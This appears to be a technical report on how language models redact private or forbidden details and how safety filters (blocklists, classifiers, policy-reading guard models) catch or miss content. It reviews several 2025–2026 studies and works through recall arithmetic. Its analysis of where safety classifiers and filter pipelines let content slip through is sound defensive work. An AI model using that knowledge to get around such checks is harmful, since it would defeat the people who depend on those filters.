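There is little evidence on how often models fail to follow even the simpler request. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They generated small training sets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect, so the data must not name the behaviour. They listed 7 to 45 forbidden strings for each of eight behaviours. For example, the list for a preference for university careers includes "professor", "tenure" and "research".

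In three of the researchers' four methods, a program removes or rejects text that contains a listed word, using whole-word matching. In the fourth, the researchers tell the models that write the data never to use the listed words, but they don't discard anything. Their description of the lists doesn't say how often the words appeared anyway. They released 2,235 datasets from the fourth method, so anyone could count the appearances with a simple search.

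### Documents about people who don't exist

There is better evidence on the harder request. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, tested whether models can remove chosen details from long documents full of private information. Nobody can publish a large collection of real medical notes and bank letters, so they generated 1.4 million synthetic records in four steps:

1. A program picks a first name from US Social Security data, and a language model invents the rest of a profile, including a surname, a passport number, an email address and a life event.
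2. The model suggests kinds of document that might contain this person's details, such as a bill for psychotherapy, along with possible background situations and layouts. The program picks one of each at random.
3. The model writes the document and revises it up to three times. A revision replaces the draft if it scores well enough on a mix of realism, specific detail and difference from the other documents.
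4. A model labels further details in the text and groups related ones. A clinic's name, a pharmacy's name and a room number might all go under "location".

The documents average 527 words and about 39 labelled details. Seven reviewers who didn't know where the texts came from judged 113 of 128 synthetic documents natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 human-written documents.

Invented people are useful for testing this because no register lists them and no model could have read about them in training. A model that removes their names must therefore have recognised them from the text. Some institutions in the documents are real, however.

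To make the instructions, a model first rates how sensitive each detail is. The program then samples about three targets per document and randomly marks each one for removal or for generalisation (changing "March 3rd" to "early March", for example). Another model turns the targets into a request that a user might write. The request can also name details to keep.

Some requests name only a category of information. For example, "Abstract all information related to locations while keeping the city" can cover a clinic's address, a session room and the patient's home address. Other requests are close to plain string removal. One gives the exact serial number of a security token to mask, which find and replace could do.

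Kim and colleagues check each target for three kinds of leak, in this order:

- Direct leak: the original value is still in the text.
- Inference leak: an evaluator model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, guesses the value from the sanitised text, and its guess matches exactly.
- Proximity leak: the evaluator's guess from the sanitised text is at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original.

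A document counts as a full success only if no target leaks and every detail marked for keeping is still there, so a model can't pass by deleting everything. Human reviewers agreed with the evaluator on 98% of the 140 proximity leaks they reviewed in the output of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

### Nine details in ten, seven documents in ten

The researchers divided their test documents into an ordinary set of 1,042 and a hard set of 1,149. The table gives results for four of the models. Privasis-Cleaner is a small model the researchers trained for the task, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

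| Model | Test set | Targets without a leak | Documents without a leak | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 90.2% | 73.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | Ordinary | 91.5% | 74.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 75.7% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| Privasis-Cleaner-4B | Ordinary | 86.6% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 78.8% | 16.3% | 13.1% |
| o3 | Hard | 80.2% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 62.2% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
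| Privasis-Cleaner-4B | Hard | 73.3% | 14.2% | 12.4% |

GPT-5 handled 90% of the targets in the ordinary set, but it still leaked at least one in about 26% of the documents. In another 4%, it leaked nothing but also lost a detail it should have kept. If someone wants to hide where they work, a letter that still names their employer is a failure, even if nine other details were removed.

The ordinary set contains only documents on which the researchers' own procedure, run with GPT-4.1, had scored perfectly, so the 70% is not an estimate for documents in general. The hard set contains documents on which the procedure had not scored perfectly. If the two sets together are a fair sample, GPT-5 fully succeeded on about 881 of 2,191 documents, or 40%. The researchers' procedure succeeded on 48%, but its task was easier because it started from the labelled details, while GPT-5 had only the finished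 request.

Documents in the hard set are only slightly longer than those in the ordinary set, averaging 620 words compared with 569. The instructions differ more, averaging 94 words compared with 57, and 87% of the targets are groups of details, compared with 60%. GPT-5 therefore did much worse on the set where it more often had to work out which details the request covered.

Some hard documents may also be nearly impossible to get right. If the model is told to keep a detail that reveals another it should remove, it fails whatever it does. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid such conflicts by choosing details to keep that share few words with those to be removed, but two details can be closely related without sharing any words.

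All of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### How small misses add up

A document is clean only if the model gets every item right. If it succeeds on each item with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that it cleans a document with n items is:

s^n

If a model has a 98% chance of removing each sensitive reference, and misses are independent, it will remove all 20 references in a document about 67% of the time (0.98^20). About a third of such documents would still contain at least one.

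| Success on each item | 3 items | 10 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To clean 95% of documents with 20 items each, a model would need to succeed on about 99.74% of items, missing no more than about one in 390.

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misunderstands an instruction may miss six items in one document and none in the next, which leaves more documents clean than the formula predicts. If we don't assume independence, a model that removes 98% of items, with 20 items per document, could leave anywhere from 60% of documents clean, if no document has more than one miss, to 98%, if all the misses fall in the same few documents.

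GPT-5's results on the ordinary set fit the formula with n at about 2.9, since 0.902^2.9 is about 74%. The instructions in the collection average 2.9 targets, but the match is partly luck, because one target can be a group of several details. The hard set corresponds to about 7.6 items. If GPT-5 had kept its 90% success rate on each item, it would have left about 45% of the hard documents free of leaks instead of 16%. The extra items therefore explain part of the drop, and a lower per-item success rate explains the rest.

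### Short passages and one target at a time

The researchers' own procedure breaks the job into smaller ones:

1. Split the document at paragraph breaks and other natural boundaries until no piece is longer than 512 characters, roughly 80 words.
2. Take one target and have a model pick out the pieces that mention it.
3. Mark the exact words in each of those pieces.
4. Write one instruction for the target. If the detail needs generalising, the model reads all the relevant pieces together first, so that a date doesn't become "early March" in one paragraph and "this spring" in another.
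5. Apply the instruction to each relevant piece, go on to the next target, and finally join the pieces up again.

With the text split into pieces, the model never has to find several things at once in a long text. Performance was best with pieces of 512 characters. Pieces of 128 characters often lacked the context the model needed, and at 2,048 characters the model had trouble, much as it did with whole documents. Cleaning 10,000 documents this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $1,100, or 11 cents each.

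The procedure still depends on the second step. If the model doesn't recognise that a piece mentions the target, no later step changes that piece.

Kim and colleagues ran this procedure with two other models to produce about 37,000 training examples, each with an original document, an instruction and a cleaned version. Training Privasis-Cleaner on these examples raised its full success rate on the ordinary set from 54% to 72.5%, slightly above GPT-5 and o3.

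The small model's lead over GPT-5 is a little misleading for an operator who worries mainly about misses. It left 72.8% of ordinary documents without a leak, slightly fewer than GPT-5 did. It came out ahead because it preserved everything it should have kept in 98.7% of documents, compared with 92.7% for GPT-5. Its greater advantage is that people can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send private documents to an outside company.

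On NaP², a separate dataset of texts that people had rewritten to protect privacy, the model leaked 10% of the time, the same rate as a model trained on that dataset. This shows that it didn't simply learn the quirks of its own test.

### When the instruction is a policy

An organisation's confidentiality policy is usually broader than a request about three details. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) gave eleven models such policies along with 514 texts by real people: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. They chose texts that contained sensitive material. Some of the 187 policies are narrow, such as one that protects instructors' names, while others cover all strategic business plans.

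The researchers scored the results by meaning instead of wording. With help from a language model, two annotators broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, the smallest pieces of information that a reader could infer. If a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there. The annotators marked which policies each proposition violated, and the researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether a reader could still infer the proposition from the redacted text. In tests, the model wrongly rejected 1.45% of propositions that a text supported and wrongly accepted 2.62% of those that the text no longer supported.

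The simplest method, masking, deletes only the words and phrases that match the policy. In the other methods, the model rewrites the whole text, either once or twice.

| Method | Model | Sensitive propositions removed | Harmless propositions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Masking | Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| One rewrite | GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| One rewrite | Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 68.6% |
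| Two rewrites | GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Masking with Qwen3-4B removed more sensitive information than masking with any other model, but still left almost half of it. Deleting words often isn't enough, because readers can infer the same fact from what remains. GPT-5-mini with two rewrites had the highest removal rate, but it still left 19% of the sensitive information and lost over 60% of the harmless information.

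Deleting a random 70% of the propositions would remove about 70% of the sensitive ones and keep about 30% of the harmless ones, so the two percentages would add up to 100. For every model and method that Jeon and colleagues tested, the total was between 116 and 128, with Claude Sonnet 4 with one rewrite scoring highest. The models are clearly better than chance, but much of what they gain by rewriting comes from deleting more of everything.

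These results look worse than GPT-5's 90% in *Privasis*, but the two tests measure different things. A policy on strategic plans covers far more than three chosen details, and the propositions include facts that a text only implies.

*Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users write their own redaction rules in ordinary language. A risk officer might ask it to hide contract terms and client names. The researchers used Claude to write sample rules and mark the matching passages in documents, with a reason for each, then fine-tuned Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, on these examples. The finished system splits a document into fixed-length pieces, works through the rules, and replaces each sensitive passage with a label.

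They report high precision on documents that people had marked by hand, but a model that redacts one obvious name and misses 19 others also has 100% precision. They also report that the removed information was hard to reconstruct from the redacted text. This result is more relevant to misses, because a name left in one paragraph makes it easy to fill a gap in another.

The system also explains each redaction and cites the rule behind it, which helps an auditor find unnecessary redactions. It gives no explanation for passages it missed, so the auditor still has to read the rest of the document to find them.

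### Compared with the tools they would replace

Before language models, most automatic tools for anonymising text relied on named-entity recognition, often combined with patterns for things like phone numbers. A language model with a general instruction could improve on these tools without being perfect.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tools of both kinds, along with some that swap individual words at random. They took combinations of details such as date of birth, race and marital status from a sample of US census data, added invented names and addresses, and had a language model write texts containing these details. After each tool had cleaned the texts, another model tried to work out who each text was about.

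They counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as an address. Otherwise they estimated how many people in the United States shared the details the attacker had inferred, and counted the person as re-identified if fewer than five did.

The remaining risk of re-identification was 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. Most tools barely reduced the risk from details that the texts only implied. Krčo and colleagues deliberately picked people whose details made them easy to identify, so the risk for an average document is probably lower.

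Language models generally balanced privacy and usefulness better than the tools based on named-entity recognition. Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk the most, but it often removed more text than necessary. GPT-4.1, using a general prompt that Anthropic had published for removing personal information, was more precise. The language models also handled unusual forms better and worked well in Spanish and Chinese, where the older tools often had trouble. Their main disadvantage was needing more computing power.

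The results with unusual forms are the most encouraging for unfamiliar names, because models can use context to recognise new names too. But the test uses texts about people and has no product names or model numbers, so it provides little direct evidence of how well a model would hide something like Norvane 2.

### Why a model leaves things in

A model can miss a name newer than its training cutoff, but none of the three GPT-5 failures that Kim and colleagues describe at length involves a new name.

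In the simplest case, GPT-5 had to remove a nurse's employment details, including her employer, from a Royal Darwin Hospital letter. It removed most mentions of the hospital from the body but left the name in the letterhead and under the signature. The researchers think it probably didn't recognise those two mentions as information about her employer. The instruction contained the hospital's name, so an ordinary search for that name, ignoring capitalisation, would have found both.

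About 67% of GPT-5's leaks in the ordinary set were direct leaks like this one, where the original words remained in the text. Across the models, names and dates leaked most often, perhaps partly because documents tend to repeat them.

Repeated mentions are harder to find when the wording changes. In another document, GPT-5 replaced every mention of the *Journal of South Asian Linguistics* with a placeholder, but the evaluator identified the journal from the editor's email address, which still ended in "jsal.org". The same can happen with whole phrases. In one set of therapy notes, the model is told to remove a line near the end about headaches and insomnia, but an earlier paragraph describes the same symptoms in different words.

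The hospital letter also shows how quickly the number of targets can grow. Its instruction lists 15 kinds of employment detail, from monthly pay to the roster, and also requires a change to the name of a code of conduct. At 98% success on each of the 15, a model would get them all right about 74% of the time. At 90%, GPT-5's average on the ordinary set, that falls to about 21%. A longer document adds to the problem because each detail can appear in more places. Models also had trouble with larger pieces of text, which suggests that they search long passages less thoroughly.

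A model can also read the whole text carefully and still misjudge what is sensitive. One of the policies in *RedacBench* protects "all sensitive financial information", which leaves the model to decide what counts. In one of the Enron emails, the writer asks for help financing a 134-apartment complex in San Marcos without personal guarantees from the investors. The request about guarantees clearly falls under the policy. The number of apartments and the town might not, although together they could identify the deal. Arunagiri and colleagues give a similar example, in which the dimensions of a plot of land become sensitive only when they appear with its location or in a legal agreement.

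*RAT-Bench* has some direct evidence on how much a precise instruction helps. One of its tools cleans a text repeatedly, using feedback from a model that tries to infer personal details from each version. The tool reduced the risk drastically when Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact kinds of detail that mattered, but it did worse with a generic or inaccurate set. The exact set works much like a list, except that it names kinds of information, such as date of birth, instead of individual values.

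Details that identify something only in combination are the hardest to handle. GPT-5's third failure came when it had to remove the time of the last lithium dose, 9:30 PM on 17 September, from a patient's email to a psychiatrist. It deleted the time but left in the patient's statements that they took a dose at 9:30 every evening, had missed none in the past two weeks, and had taken the last one about 15 hours before a blood test at 12:40 PM on 18 September. The evaluator worked out the time from these details.

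Combinations of details also make recall a poor measure of safety. In a hypothetical city of a million people, half the residents are women, one in ten residents is divorced, and birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 dates. If these details are independent, a text that describes a divorced woman and gives her exact date of birth would match only one or two residents.

| Details removed | Recall | Residents who still match |
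|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 2 |
| Sex and marital status | 67% | about 34 |
| Date of birth | 33% | about 50,000 |

The tool with half the recall protects her far better. A model that evaluates each detail separately might leave all three in the text, since thousands of people are divorced and dozens share her date of birth.

The phrase "the model OpenAI shelved in September" identifies a product in the same way, since neither the company nor the month would be enough alone.

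## Which designs catch names that nobody listed?

Lists and models miss somewhat different things, so developers often combine them. Whether the combination catches more than either one alone depends on how the stages are connected.

Suppose a list catches 98% of the sensitive documents in a collection and a classifier catches 95%. In series, the classifier reads only what the list has flagged, and the system removes a document only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the recall is:

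0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

In parallel, both read everything, and the system removes whatever either of them flags. A document gets through only if both miss it, so the recall is:

1 − (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.999

Adding the classifier in series lowers recall from the list's 98% to 93%, while adding it in parallel cuts misses from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The order matters even more for a name that nobody listed. "Fable finished the migration overnight" contains no word from the early-2025 list. If the list runs first and passes only its matches to the classifier, the sentence never reaches the classifier and the filter misses it. The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues has the same weakness.

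### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 99.9% figure is optimistic because errors are rarely independent. The table shows how many of 1,000 sensitive documents each arrangement catches if the errors are independent, and how many it catches if the classifier also misses all 20 documents that the list misses.

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 931 | 950 |
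| Parallel | 999 | 980 |

With complete overlap, the parallel classifier adds nothing to the list except false alarms.

A list and a classifier will probably miss some of the same texts, because some texts are hard for every method. A short message with no context has little for a list to match or a classifier to interpret. Stages can also miss the same things because they share an origin. In the biology filter, one Llama model both extracted the terms for the list and labelled the web pages used to train the classifier. A list and a classifier that date from early 2025 will both lack names that first appeared in 2026.

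Using two language models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to its posts. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect) on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and agreed more on the other posts. Much of this agreement comes from both models being right, so the score doesn't directly measure shared misses.

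Developers still run the filters in series, mainly because it saves compute. The biology list flagged only about a twelfth of the main training data, so a classifier placed after it has far less to process. Running them in series also reduces over-blocking. If the list flags 5% of harmless documents and the classifier independently flags 2%, a series system removes 0.1% of harmless documents, while a parallel system removes 6.9%.

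A series system can avoid most of the list's misses if its first stage is a small classifier with a low threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such a system for subjects like biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall select the relevant text, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Even with this selection, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

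### A trained classifier, with and without a list

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a list and a classifier in parallel. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, and compared several ways of scoring documents.

| Method | What determines the score | Cost |
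|---|---|---|
| Named-entity list | How densely listed harmful names occur | Lowest |
| FastText | Words and word pairs, weighted using labelled examples | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applying a written description of harmful content | High |
| Holdout loss | Whether a model specialised in harmful documents predicts the text much better than an ordinary one | High |

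Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these filters on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful ones. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one reached 0.94. They didn't score the list, because they had designed it to catch only part of the harmful material.

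You can't tell from an F1 of 0.94 how many documents a filter misses. A classifier with 98% recall and 90% precision has that score, and so does one with 90% recall and 98% precision.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried this classifier with the list flagging documents alongside it, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data and measured what the models had learned.

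Adding the list didn't consistently improve the trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful science. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier may already have caught much of the text containing the listed names. If so, the list and the classifier made many of the same errors. But the test provides little evidence about new names, because its questions came from an existing collection and the researchers didn't separately examine names coined after the classifier was trained. A list updated since then could still help the classifier catch those names.

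The two-step filter did worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone. The models' scores on weapons knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. Because the second step reviews only documents that the first has flagged, it can easily release harmful ones but can't catch any that the first missed. The rise is harder to explain and may be partly noise.

This was surprising because the prompted classifier had scored highest on the generated documents. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the generated ones, or that harm may be too subtle to specify in a simple prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn from labelled examples.

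Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The remaining advantage could come from documents the filter missed or from general science that the researchers wanted to keep.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

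When only one sentence in a document is sensitive, a document filter must either remove the whole document or let the sentence through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by judging each token separately. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related biology.

One article in Rathi and Radford's data is about hydroponic farming and briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A token filter can remove those few words and keep the text about farming. They either replaced each medical token with a marker or left it visible but prevented the model from learning to predict it.

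A simple keyword filter can also delete single words, but this classifier uses the text on both sides. It needs that context for a word like "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. To create the training labels, the researchers marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features inside another language model. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any sign of medical content, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". This would probably help the classifier catch an unfamiliar drug name in the middle of a medical phrase, although the researchers didn't test new names separately.

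The researchers tested filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering.

They also measured how much computing power a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models did. For their largest models, this was about a 7,000th of the computing power used to train the token-filtered model, and about a 30th of that used to train the document-filtered model. The practical gap between the two methods was smaller than these ratios suggest, since both brought the models close to guessing on two medical exams, though token filtering lowered scores further on one of them.

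The classifier that judges every token has only 224 million parameters and uses a small fraction of the compute needed to train the main model. Labeling individual words is unnecessary, because classifiers trained with one label per sentence or document worked only slightly less well.

The classifier's F1 on web text was 0.89, so some medical tokens got through. When Rathi and Radford added errors at random, the filter quickly became less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, which caught more medical text but also removed more harmless text. A token that helps a model learn medicine without looking medical can still get through.

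### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never reads the rules that the labellers followed. Changing the rules therefore means labelling new examples and training again. A policy-reading classifier receives the rules together with the text each time it makes a decision. A company that wants to catch references to AI models could give it this policy:

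"Flag any reference to a specific AI model, whether by full name, short name, version number or description. Fable is an Anthropic model and Astra is an OpenAI model. Do not flag traditional fables or the Opel Astra."

The policy's first sentence can catch an unlisted name if the context shows that it belongs to an AI model. The second gives the classifier names it might not recognise, and the third deals with over-blocking that a plain list couldn't avoid. When a new model appears, someone can add its name to the policy in a minute, but as with a blocklist, they have to hear of it first.

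OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, works this way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives their accuracy under several policies at once as 46.3% and 43.6%. These scores are low partly because a model got credit for a text only if it was right about every policy. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model would need about 93% accuracy on each policy to score 46%.

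OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons through a policy, and that this reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. A smaller model can reduce both. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that answers in less than a fifth of a second and runs on a single graphics card.

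One method trained a model on the same text under contradictory policies. A post might violate a strict hate-speech policy but be acceptable under a lenient one, so the model had to read the policy and couldn't succeed just by learning what hate speech usually looks like. The model was then tested on posts and policy variations that had been kept out of training.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
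|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 64% | 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 95% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 100% | 17% |

A tool powered by GPT-4 did much of the labelling for CoPE's training, and people reviewed cases where its answers conflicted, so CoPE may have an advantage on tests labelled in a similar way. On an outside hate-speech test, CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84%.

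The policies also had to be clear enough for independent readers to make nearly identical decisions, and Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided criteria that required outside information. A rule against mentioning hateful words meets these requirements better than one against mentioning unreleased products, because readers can't tell from the text alone whether a product has been released.

### Do they follow the policy they are given?

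Majumdar and colleagues compared policy-reading models with Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines software and human moderators. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves. The table shows how well each system matched their labels on a random sample of about 1,000 posts.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | 55% | 67% | 60% |
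| Gemma 4 with Bluesky's policy | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 4 with Bluesky's policy | 30% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama-Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama-Guard 4 with its own categories | 9% | 42% | 14% |

When general models read the policy, they were clearly better at finding posts that Bluesky had missed. But only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so each recall figure depends on about two dozen posts, and small differences between models mean little.

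Detailed rules improved the results, mostly by reducing false alarms. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the complete policy and 61 with only the category names and descriptions. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or around a cent per post.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples of earlier decisions. With typical examples of each kind of violation, Gemma's recall rose to 92%, but its precision fell to 31%, its F1 score fell slightly, and it processed only about ten posts a minute. An operator who cares most about avoiding missed violations might accept that trade-off.

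Llama-Guard did badly even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, and worse than Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from. Training on fixed categories had apparently made it harder to adapt to a different policy. *DynaGuard* (2025) gives the example of a company that doesn't want its chatbot to offer refunds. General categories of harm don't cover refunds or the name of an unreleased product.

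*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem when guards had to judge records of AI agents' actions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught only 27% of the violations in the paper's own test and 2% of those in DynaBench, the test that accompanies *DynaGuard*. A DynaGuard model of the same size, trained to follow custom policies, caught 66% and 67%.

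Even these models' accuracy seems to depend on the policies they were trained on. The AdaGuard model of that size judged 89% of records correctly on its own developers' test, compared with 67% for DynaGuard. On DynaBench, DynaGuard scored 74% and AdaGuard 72%. A company with an unusual policy should expect results closer to the lower figures until it has run its own test.

Editing the policy is therefore easy, but the edit may not have the intended effect. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image guardrails often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about text that hasn't changed. Adding "Fable" to a policy could affect decisions about unrelated text, so a maintainer should rerun earlier test cases after each edit.

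The remaining misses happen when the classifier doesn't recognise a name as a name, or when it overlooks or misreads a rule. A policy that explains the word "fable" makes "Everyone preferred fable in the end" easier to classify, but the sentence could still be about a story.

### Looking up an unfamiliar name

A filter can also gather information before classifying a text. A program marks the possible names, searches for the unfamiliar ones, and gives the results to the classifier along with the passage. The search can cover a public register, a company glossary or the web. For "GPT-6 Astra", one news article would be enough to identify the name. For "Astra was slow today", a search would return results about both the car and the AI model, and the classifier would need the rest of the document to tell which one was meant.

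A small classifier has few facts to draw on without a search. OpenAI gave the two gpt-oss-safeguard models about 4,000 short factual questions without internet access. The larger model answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly, while the smaller model answered 7% correctly and 90% incorrectly. Both rarely declined to answer. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on such a model to flag unfamiliar names and request help. Having the program look up every name outside a known set is safer.

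Direct measurements of this design in safety filters are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that example sentences helped models define unfamiliar Chinese terms, though a real search may return text that is less helpful than those examples.

Some systems look up earlier decisions instead of facts about a name. In *Case as Judge*, the program retrieves stored cases that resemble the new text, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. The maintainer can change the rules by relabeling cases, without retraining anything. A new name could match an old case if it appears in a familiar kind of sentence, but probably not otherwise.

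Similar examples can also mislead a model. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models the ten most similar moderated posts for each kind of violation, the models flagged too many posts and their F1 scores fell sharply. Only ten of the examples were safe posts, so most of the examples broke the rules.

Each look-up takes time, although a program can store the result for the next document that contains the name. Searching outside the company can also reveal the name of a secret project. An internal glossary avoids this, but somebody has to enter the project first. If a look-up finds nothing, the filter shouldn't treat the name as harmless, because the name may be too new to have been recorded.

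### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

The gaming platform Roblox has to check chat messages while people are playing, so it can't use a large model for all of them. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes three components:

- Rules that staff can use to block content within minutes of a real-world event.
- Small specialised models that handle ordinary messages quickly but are weak on terms whose use is evolving.
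- Very large models that take more context into account and decide the cases about which the small ones are uncertain.

ITZine, a Russian-language technology site, reports that Roblox sends new slang to its large model and accepts that the filter may not recognise all of it at first. But Roblox itself says that a message goes to the large model when the small one is uncertain. New slang often causes uncertainty, but a small model can also misread a new term confidently.

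Roblox says the combined system made misses 20 times less common for messages that share or request personal information, such as phone numbers and social media handles. Handles are a reasonable comparison for unlisted names because many are new to the filter, though phrases like "add me on" often make them easier to detect. Roblox gives no starting rate, but if the old filter missed 40 of every 100 such messages, the new one would miss two. The company reports no comparable figure for slang.

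The small model's confident mistakes limit this design's recall. Suppose the small model correctly flags 70 of 100 sensitive messages, is uncertain about 20 and confidently passes ten. If the large model catches 18 of the 20 uncertain ones, recall is 88%. Even a perfect large model couldn't raise it above 90%, because the ten passed messages never reach it. A message containing a name like "fable" is likely to be among those ten.

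The saving can still be large. If the large model costs 100 times as much per message as the small one and runs on 5% of messages, the whole system costs about six times as much as the small model alone. Running the large model on every message would cost 100 times as much. Sending more messages to the large model raises both the cost and the maximum recall the system can reach.

Roblox notes that very large models are too slow for real-time chat and can increase false alarms. OpenAI sometimes lets a conversation continue while its Safety Reasoner checks it, so users get quick answers but may briefly see unsafe text before the system intervenes.

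### Removing every name that isn't permitted

All of these designs let a name through unless something marks it as sensitive. An operator can instead keep a list of permitted names and replace every other name with a placeholder, including names the operator has never heard of. If the list contains only "Excel", the sentence "Priya tested Norvane 2 in Leeds using Excel" becomes "[Name] tested [name] in [name] using Excel".

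A list of permitted names also goes out of date, but it usually fails by removing harmless new names that nobody has added. Readers notice the gaps and complain, whereas the names that an outdated blocklist misses can go unnoticed. The method blocks many harmless names, especially in news or research, where many names are new and most are harmless. It works better where few names need to stay, as in a hospital report that only has to mention standard drugs and units.

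Published measurements of complete systems of this kind are also hard to find, but such a system can't catch names that its name-finding step misses. The winning system in the 2017 contest on emerging names found only about a third of those names. Current models should do much better, but even a low miss rate would leave a forbidden name in many long documents.

The operator can add a cruder rule that replaces any word containing a digit or missing from a dictionary. That would catch "N2" and "norvane-pilot" in the hospital's note, along with many typing errors and technical terms. It wouldn't catch "fable", because that is a dictionary word.

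A permitted name can also acquire a second meaning. If a car dealer added "Astra" to its allowlist in 2025, the filter would let through references to OpenAI's model of the same name a year later. The maintainer would have to notice the new meaning, just as a blocklist's maintainer has to notice a new name.

Descriptions are even harder to catch. In "the model OpenAI shelved in September", the filter could replace only "OpenAI", and many readers could probably still identify the model.

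## How can one find out what a filter missed?

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they are in text that nobody has read. The filter's log records only matches, so it doesn't include them. Complaints are rare too, since someone who receives a document containing a forbidden name may not know that the filter should have removed the name. Operators can still estimate the number of misses, though every method has its own blind spots.

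### Reading a sample of what got through

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the documents the filter let through. In the earlier example, it let through 920 documents, 40 of them sensitive. Someone who reads a quarter of the 920, or 230, should find about ten misses and can estimate that there are about 40 in total. The filter also caught 60 sensitive documents, so its recall is about 60%.

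A reader who checks a sample and finds no misses can only put an upper limit on the miss rate. If a share p of cases are misses, the chance of drawing n cases without a miss is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases without a miss, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% for 100 cases and 1.3% for 230, the number of labelled documents behind the AI list in *Alignment Pretraining*. If the reader finds one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

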